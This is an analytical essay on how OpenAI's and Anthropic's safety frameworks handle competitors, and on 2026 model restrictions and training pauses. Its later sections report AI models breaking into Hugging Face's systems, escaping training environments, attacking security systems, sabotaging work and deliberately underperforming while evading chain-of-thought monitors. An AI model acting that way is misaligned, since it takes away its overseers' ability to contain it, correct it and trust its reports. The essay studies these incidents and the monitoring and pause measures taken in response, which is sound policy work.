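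This wording gives Google more freedom than OpenAI's rule gives OpenAI. Google didn't have to confirm that a specific rival had released a dangerous model, announce a change or stay more protective than its rivals. It could have just pointed out that the industry hadn't adopted the same measures, which was already true. But the passage reads more like an appeal for common standards than a plan to abandon them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the framework that September, in a post that Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, so the February wording may no longer be the company's rule.

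Meta's framework of February 2025 instead put the comparison into the thresholds themselves. A model reached Meta's most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If another available model or tool already made the scenario possible, Meta's model might never reach that level.

Suppose that a rival has released an open-weight model that helps beginners make a known biological weapon, and that OpenAI and Meta each build a model with the same ability. OpenAI's model would count as High, because the company compares it with the tools of 2021, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether it may weaken the safeguards. Under the 2025 wording of Meta's framework, Meta could conclude that its model doesn't reach the most serious level, so it would have no exception to announce. Meta has since published a fuller framework.

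Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across companies over time. Anthropic has similar clauses with a longer history. OpenAI's version is more restrictive than the 2025 wording at Google DeepMind and Meta, mainly because it requires public disclosure. It is also the only one of the three that requires the company to stay more careful than the rival it is reacting to.

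### Has OpenAI used the rule?

OpenAI has not publicly announced an adjustment under section 4.3. Because the rule requires an announcement, this is fairly good evidence that the company hasn't used it, if it follows its own framework. This is not evidence about section 4.2.

OpenAI probably had an opportunity to use this rule. It has treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had narrowly passed GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. An index score doesn't establish that a model is High under OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a competitor had released a High model without comparable safeguards.

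OpenAI's published safeguards became stronger instead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved its protections against hacking with each launch after February. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, doesn't mention rivals' models as a reason for accepting more risk.

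This doesn't prove that OpenAI resisted competitive pressure. Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, so a weaker open model gave it little excuse to relax its safeguards. Many of the new protections also guard against a model's own unauthorized actions, and the argument about marginal risk doesn't apply to those. The company was already under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, so publicly announcing weaker safeguards then would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI's critics doubted that having to announce such a change would deter the company, but it may be doing so. However, the same embarrassment could lead a company to rely on the baseline in section 4.2 and announce nothing.

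OpenAI has begun to replace the Preparedness Framework. Its legal framework, published on May 28, 2026, still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite prompted by models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

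In the 2025 text, OpenAI anticipated an update before any model became Critical, but it released Astra on September 3 under the existing version. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices on September 28, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and it does not appear to have published a third version since. In the August announcement, OpenAI gave security and alignment as its reasons for the revision and didn't say whether it would keep the rule on rivals.

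## Anthropic's change from a unilateral pause to conditions on its lead

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't make its own models safe enough. It wouldn't accept other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, and so rejected the idea behind OpenAI's later rule on rivals that lack safeguards. By February 2026 it had replaced this promise with commitments that depend on whether it is ahead and how careful its competitors are. Anthropic gave competition as a reason in the policy itself, and companies have rarely been so open about its influence.

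### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modeled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the rules for biology laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminal groups were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could deploy it, experts had to try to get dangerous help from it and fail.

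Anthropic wrote in bold type that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than these precautions. It planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a rough measure of the computing power and improved methods used to build a model. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training while it investigated. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

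In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by arguing that it added little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic could later move a model to a lower safety level if defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' language models had made it easier to find. If those models pose a catastrophic risk, Anthropic explained, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

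The policy made one exception, for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help prevent that. The company would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. A competitor with a better product and fewer safety tests would not have qualified.

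### A broader exception in 2024

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The exception now applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

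Anthropic's policy therefore included the argument from marginal risk 16 months before the controversial rewrite and six months before OpenAI adopted a similar rule. Anthropic's version did not require the company to stay more careful than the rival.

But the main text still firmly promised that if Anthropic couldn't protect a model's weights to the ASL-3 standard, it would pause the training of any other model at least as capable. In the worst case, it would withdraw a model from the public or delete the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception was in footnote 17, which helps explain why many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

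Anthropic also loosened the policy in ways it did not link to rivals. In version 2.0 it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of employees from whom it had to protect ASL-3 models. Anthropic argued that very few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main way the relevant harms would happen.

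That same month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it could no longer rule out that its newest models would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It did not wait for competitors to do the same. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like the policy. A unilateral rule can therefore make a leading company more careful, at least when the required safeguards are not too burdensome.

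### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that version 2 started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its competitors were careless. Version 3.0 starts with weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

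Most importantly, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It also stopped promising to protect the weights of its most advanced future models against theft by governments, and now recommends that level of security for the industry instead. Finally, it dropped the requirement that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic write a formal case that it has made the risks from misaligned models acceptable.

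Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which include separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for people who report ways around the protections. It also kept the anonymous channel for staff to report violations and the yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but they say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even these remaining commitments.

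The most useful addition is probably the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. A system card describes one model, while a Risk Report assesses the overall risk from the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify that risk. It also covers models that only employees use, if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Outsiders otherwise learn little about such models. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals such as keeping complete records of its AI development and searching them for suspicious behavior. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them.

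Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added what Anthropic (2026) called a clarification, that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July revision reduced openness. It requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, which previously went to all staff with ordinary clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions.

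### Three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) contains three clauses that depend on competitors. Unlike the old exception, they describe when competition makes Anthropic do more.

Two of them concern only "highly capable" models, a term with a demanding definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has become about twice as fast, plausibly because AI is automating the research, and seems likely to keep accelerating. These are the commitments:

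- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. This duty ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.
- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay its own models until it does.
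- A competitor has a better safeguard. The safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than its own version, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This applies to models of any capability.

Neither commitment to delay covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The second commitment requires strong evidence about all of Anthropic's competitors, so one careless competitor is enough to cancel it. A model that makes biological weapons much easier to build but can't automate AI research wouldn't trigger either commitment, though Anthropic would still have to apply its ASL-3 safeguards.

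The new rules also reverse the effect of uncertainty. In version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as dangerous. Under Appendix A, if Anthropic can't tell how far ahead of its competitors it is or how careful they are, it has no duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

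### When a rival closes the gap during a delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model on January 1 and has clear evidence that its nearest competitor needs ten more months to build one. Anthropic's staff estimate that they need eight months to show that the risk is contained. For example, they have to secure the weights against foreign intelligence services and find out whether the model would sabotage their research. Under the first commitment, Anthropic delays the model.

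At the end of April, the competitor adopts a newly published training method. Anthropic learns that the competitor will have a similar model by the end of May, five months earlier than expected. If Anthropic concludes that one month isn't a significant lead, its first commitment to delay ends with half of the safety work unfinished.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor and any other company about to reach this level have good safeguards, the second commitment applies, and Anthropic has to keep delaying until its own safeguards are at least as good. If the competitor's safeguards are weak, or if Anthropic can't tell, neither commitment applies. Anthropic could still finish the work, but Appendix A would no longer require it.

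If Anthropic released the model immediately, it would have lost five months of lead and cut its safety work by four months, a pass-through of 80 percent. If the competitor had gained only one month, Anthropic would probably have finished all of its safety work, and pass-through would have been zero. Small advances by a follower may therefore have no effect on the leader's safety work, while an advance that brings the follower close enough can end the leader's delay all at once.

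The earlier versions would have treated the same event differently:

| Version | Anthropic's duty once the competitor is a month away |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Continue the pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 and 2025) | Continue the pause, but Anthropic may lower the required safeguards if the competitor lacks equivalent ones and poses a serious risk |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Continue the delay only if all competitors near this level have strong safety measures |

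The published method in this example is follower uplift with an indirect effect. A delay alone also shortens the lead. Each month that Anthropic waits brings the competitor a month closer, so if the safety work takes longer than the original lead, the commitment will expire before the work is done.

Anthropic's rule still has a reasonable logic. A company that is far ahead can prevent the most harm by waiting, since nobody else can offer the same dangerous abilities, and it also risks the least. But such leads may not exist. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic went from a tie with OpenAI to a narrow lead within a few weeks. If competition stays that close, Anthropic may never have clear evidence that it is well ahead, so the first commitment may never apply. The policy also doesn't define how many months make a lead significant.

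### Going ahead because others will

If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model because competitors pose similar risks, it has to follow a separate procedure. Under the general rule for Risk Reports, Anthropic will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

Anthropic has further duties when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

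The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. This is stricter than version 2, whose footnote required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation but set no special approval for a particular model, although the board did have to approve changes to the policy. Unlike OpenAI's rule, though, the new procedure doesn't require the company to remain more protective than its rivals.

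The timing is a possible weakness. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, and the policy doesn't make clear whether the board and the Trust must approve the report before the company acts on the argument. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports.

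It isn't clear whether Anthropic has ever used the procedure. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky said he thought Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, so the first Risk Report, which accompanied the new policy, presumably didn't need the argument. The policy's changelog to July 2026 records no use of it, but the changelog lists edits to the policy rather than decisions about models, so a later Risk Report could still have relied on marginal risk.

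### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

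But Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept those words in July. So Anthropic gave up the pause because of what it expected its rivals to do, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The nearest precedent is its decision in 2022 to hold back an early version of Claude.

Anthropic also had reasons for the change that would have applied even with weaker competition. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.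 Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it couldn't persuade many people with such uncertain evidence.

The higher safety levels caused a different problem. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but it expected them to require protection against the most capable governments. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the best-equipped state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the required security and resistance to misuse by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily,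 but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Without that penalty, the company may find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports. This is a good argument for separating risk measurements from the consequences they trigger, but it applies to any rule that penalizes companies for dangerous models, including a law.

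Finally, Anthropic had expected more regulation. It wrote that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and economic growth first. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but reply that Anthropic should then campaign harder for strong rules, because by its own logic only such rules could solve the problem, and its efforts seemed to fall short.

These reasons developed over a long time. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalled that many employees could follow early discussions of something similar in January 2025. The new version appeared a year later, so it is unlikely that Anthropic was reacting to a particular rival's release in early 2026. Competition probably contributed over the longer term by making a pause look futile.

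### The broken promise

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic benefited from a promise that people believed, and then withdrew it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Before the policy was rewritten, a critic complained online that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

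Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He saw the policy mainly as a way to make companies work harder on safeguards and to try out rules that governments might adopt. He wished the original version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

Version 1.0 doesn't support that last point well. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or changing some of the tests. Karnofsky joined the company full-time only in January 2025, so he may be describing his own expectations accurately, but Anthropic had given the public different ones. Thomas, who supports the new version, conceded that the company and many of its employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He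 wrote that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

Anthropic followed the correct procedure for changing the policy, and it dropped the pause before the rule had forced it to stop. Even Mowshowitz and Habryka don't think it should have paused only because it once promised to. Mowshowitz credits it with announcing the change in advance instead of making it quietly just before a release. But if a company can withdraw a commitment once it looks too burdensome, the commitment is of little use in the situations it was written for. The same is true of Appendix A, which Anthropic can also revise.

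Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so they preferred that it say so and offer more transparency in return. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote when necessary, but they feared this would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The marginal-risk procedure in version 3 creates the same temptation, although Anthropic now also has to convince its board and the Trust.

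They also pointed out that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will attract far less attention than breaking a pledge to pause. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. Chris Painter of METR, in a TIME article quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

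### A self-fulfilling race

Another objection is that Anthropic helps create the race it fears. If each company keeps going because it expects the others to, Anthropic's announcement confirms that expectation, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. Mowshowitz argues that the announcement will make competitors less willing to accept sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything comparable.

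Karnofsky answered that the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other, because he thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also thinks a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff, whereas a company that is winning is better placed to propose that everyone slow down.

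He is probably right about some competitors, but a commitment to pause can still influence the rest. The second scenario in Appendix A has a related problem. Suppose two companies adopt it and each is willing to be as careful as the other. Each has to delay only once it has strong evidence of the other's safety measures, so if both wait for that evidence before investing in their own, neither ever starts. One of them has to invest first and show its results. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to do this, but Karnofsky expects that it would, by publishing good evidence that its models are safe or sharing it privately with the relevant companies.

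### Checking whether Anthropic complies

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its new commitments. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, whether the evidence about its competitors is strong and whether its safeguards are as good as theirs. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will effectively judge its own compliance. They suggest additions that would be easy to make, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

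Karnofsky agreed that the threshold for mandatory outside review should ideally be lower, but argued that nobody had much experience with such reviews and that a firm requirement for later models would push Anthropic to practice now. The company had already begun an outside review of its first Risk Report, although the policy didn't require one. He described Appendix A as a signal of the company's intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem. On that view, people who want to know how Anthropic will treat a dangerous model have to look mainly at what it does. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk if stopping would be expensive, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at real cost.

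## Models restricted or paused in 2026

In April 2026, within two months of adopting its new policy, Anthropic chose not to offer the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered a leap over earlier models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models. Both companies had close rivals, so these decisions are the strongest evidence against the idea that leaders simply become less careful as others catch up.

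### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. A head start like this helps defenders more when the leading company is further ahead. If a rival releases a similar model without restrictions two weeks later, the defenders will have fixed very little.

Anthropic's lead in hacking ability was probably a matter of months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, meaning that models improving at the earlier pace would have reached its level about seven months later. Some rivals may have been less than seven months behind, since OpenAI or Google could have had a similar model in private. By August, OpenAI suspected that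 one of its unreleased models had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was the model's capabilities, not how close its competitors were. No rule about competitors appears to have required the restriction. Anthropic's new commitment to delay when it has a clear lead covers only models that could replace its entire research staff, and the company doesn't seem to have been applying it here.

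Anthropic's decision to hold back the model also has less flattering explanations. The danger may have been smaller than it sounded, since Epoch AI found it unclear how much the model had improved in practice at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and Anthropic may have wanted to keep competitors from training on the model's outputs. Even so, it gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, a real cost in a market where the ranking changes within weeks.

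On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose harmless request looks suspicious gets a worse answer instead of a refusal, and an attacker doesn't get the strongest model's help if the system recognizes the attack. Anthropic could therefore sell most of what the model could do without waiting for the rest of the industry to catch up. The restriction was much shorter than the seven months in Epoch AI's estimate, but it is unclear whether competition shortened it or the safeguards were ready.

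### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in the summer. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Astra reaching this level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

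The word "pause" covers several measures, none of which stopped all of OpenAI's research:

| Time (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or limited | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work, afterward and under stricter controls |
| August 7 | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Work with Astra that met them |
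| August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many tasks involving Astra or hacking | Smaller training runs and tests of the models' behavior |
| August 28 | Some small experimental runs | The largest run, which OpenAI restarted |
| September 3 | Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions | General release of Astra |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Models often run code and use other tools at this stage, so a model that misbehaves can do damage before it is released. OpenAI used its two-week pause in training to make its research systems harder to break out of and to extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

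OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in its computing needs. Automated monitors now check reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, they check all work with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much inference compute (computing power for running a model rather than adjusting its weights) as the work they check, though this varies a lot from task to task. When the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

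This overhead may be better evidence of caution than the pause, because every day it uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. However, some of the new caution made up for earlier gaps in monitoring, which OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't applied to all training runs in which models used tools. A company that had monitored everything from the start might have had less reason to pause.

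### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, so it broke this rule if the rule requires a complete stop as soon as the company suspects that a model is Critical.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the rule requires it to specify the safeguards, not to finish them. On August 7 it published a list of stricter controls, including isolated testing environments and encryption of the model's weights. It paused the Astra work that fell short of these controls, while work that already met them could continue. But the published list was general. On August 18 OpenAI described requirements it had defined and begun to implement in the weeks since the breach, so some work on Astra may have continued before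 the company had settled the full standard.

OpenAI could also argue, less convincingly, that the rule didn't apply in August because the company didn't confirm the Critical rating until its September 1 announcement. But if only a confirmed rating counts, a company can avoid a halt by not confirming the rating until its safeguards are ready. The argument also conflicts with OpenAI's own behavior, since the company treated a possible Critical rating as a reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring a slowdown, and Fortune described it as a commitment to pause. OpenAI seems to have followed the rule's purpose for its riskiest training but interpreted its wording in its own favor for the rest.

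### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it announced that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. OpenAI also monitored the released model whenever it used tools. If a monitor flagged a possible unauthorized action, it could pause the task for the user to review. For customers using Astra through OpenAI's API, it could stop the task instead.

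OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It released the model anyway rather than wait for more precise safeguards, which left customers with some of the inconvenience. This is a sensible way to be careful when releasing a model quickly, as long as the safeguards err on the side of blocking too much.

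The evidence on whether they were strong enough is mixed. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task they had been assigned. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

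But OpenAI also acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra has more control over what appears there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests with such instructions. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had strengthened during the delay, yet it released Astra knowing that this safeguard had become less reliable in one important way.

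### A second pause, and Anthropic's response

On September 20, 17 days after the release, another OpenAI model got around the restrictions of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products were not affected. The company said it would never resume that training run and would start a new one with more work on alignment.

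This incident shows that OpenAI's research systems still weren't secure after the summer's work, although they had apparently improved. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged the incident less serious than earlier ones but still paused again, which suggests that the August pause was more than a one-time gesture.

Anthropic initially saw no need to do the same. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But earlier that month, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

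Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models escaped from test environments. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. If the report is accurate, Anthropic gave up a good deal of product development for safety, even though it had said a pause like OpenAI's was unnecessary.

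### Three explanations for short delays

The simplest explanation is that competition still allowed these companies to be careful. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while Anthropic already had Fable 5 on the market, and by late October Astra was only tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's leaders later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If leading companies cut a month of safety work for every month of lead they lost, we would expect OpenAI to have rushed Astra's release instead.

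The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company knows how long the delay was. By September 11, demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers loses less revenue by launching a few weeks later. Anthropic and Meta had also reported escapes from test environments, and a company that pauses loses less of its lead when its rivals are busy with the same problem.

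Another explanation is that the incidents forced OpenAI to act. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it stopped some research immediately after that breach, before it suspected that Astra was Critical, and its September pause also followed an escape. A source told Axios that the breach had started a broader shift in how the AI companies thought about scaling up safely. So the incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than anything else. They don't explain the restriction on Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic cited the model's abilities rather than an accident.

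The delays may also have been short because rivals were close. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* argued that commercial pressure made the pause significant but might also end it. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards it still wanted to refine and a known weakness in its monitoring, and another model escaped soon afterward. These events give the argument some indirect support, since they are what one would expect if OpenAI had resumed work a little too early.

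But OpenAI didn't mention competitors as a reason for resuming, and it restarted the large training run only after putting the new requirements in place. A company without rivals might also have decided that four weeks was enough. Most plausibly, the breach made OpenAI stop and competition discouraged it from stopping for long, although the evidence for the effect of competition is much weaker.

### The White House accord

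A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or get ahead, so it has an interest in getting them to pause too. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though Siddiqui notes that they might find it hard to agree. Dario Amodei had called for somewhat slower progress at the frontier, and Altman publicly supported the idea.

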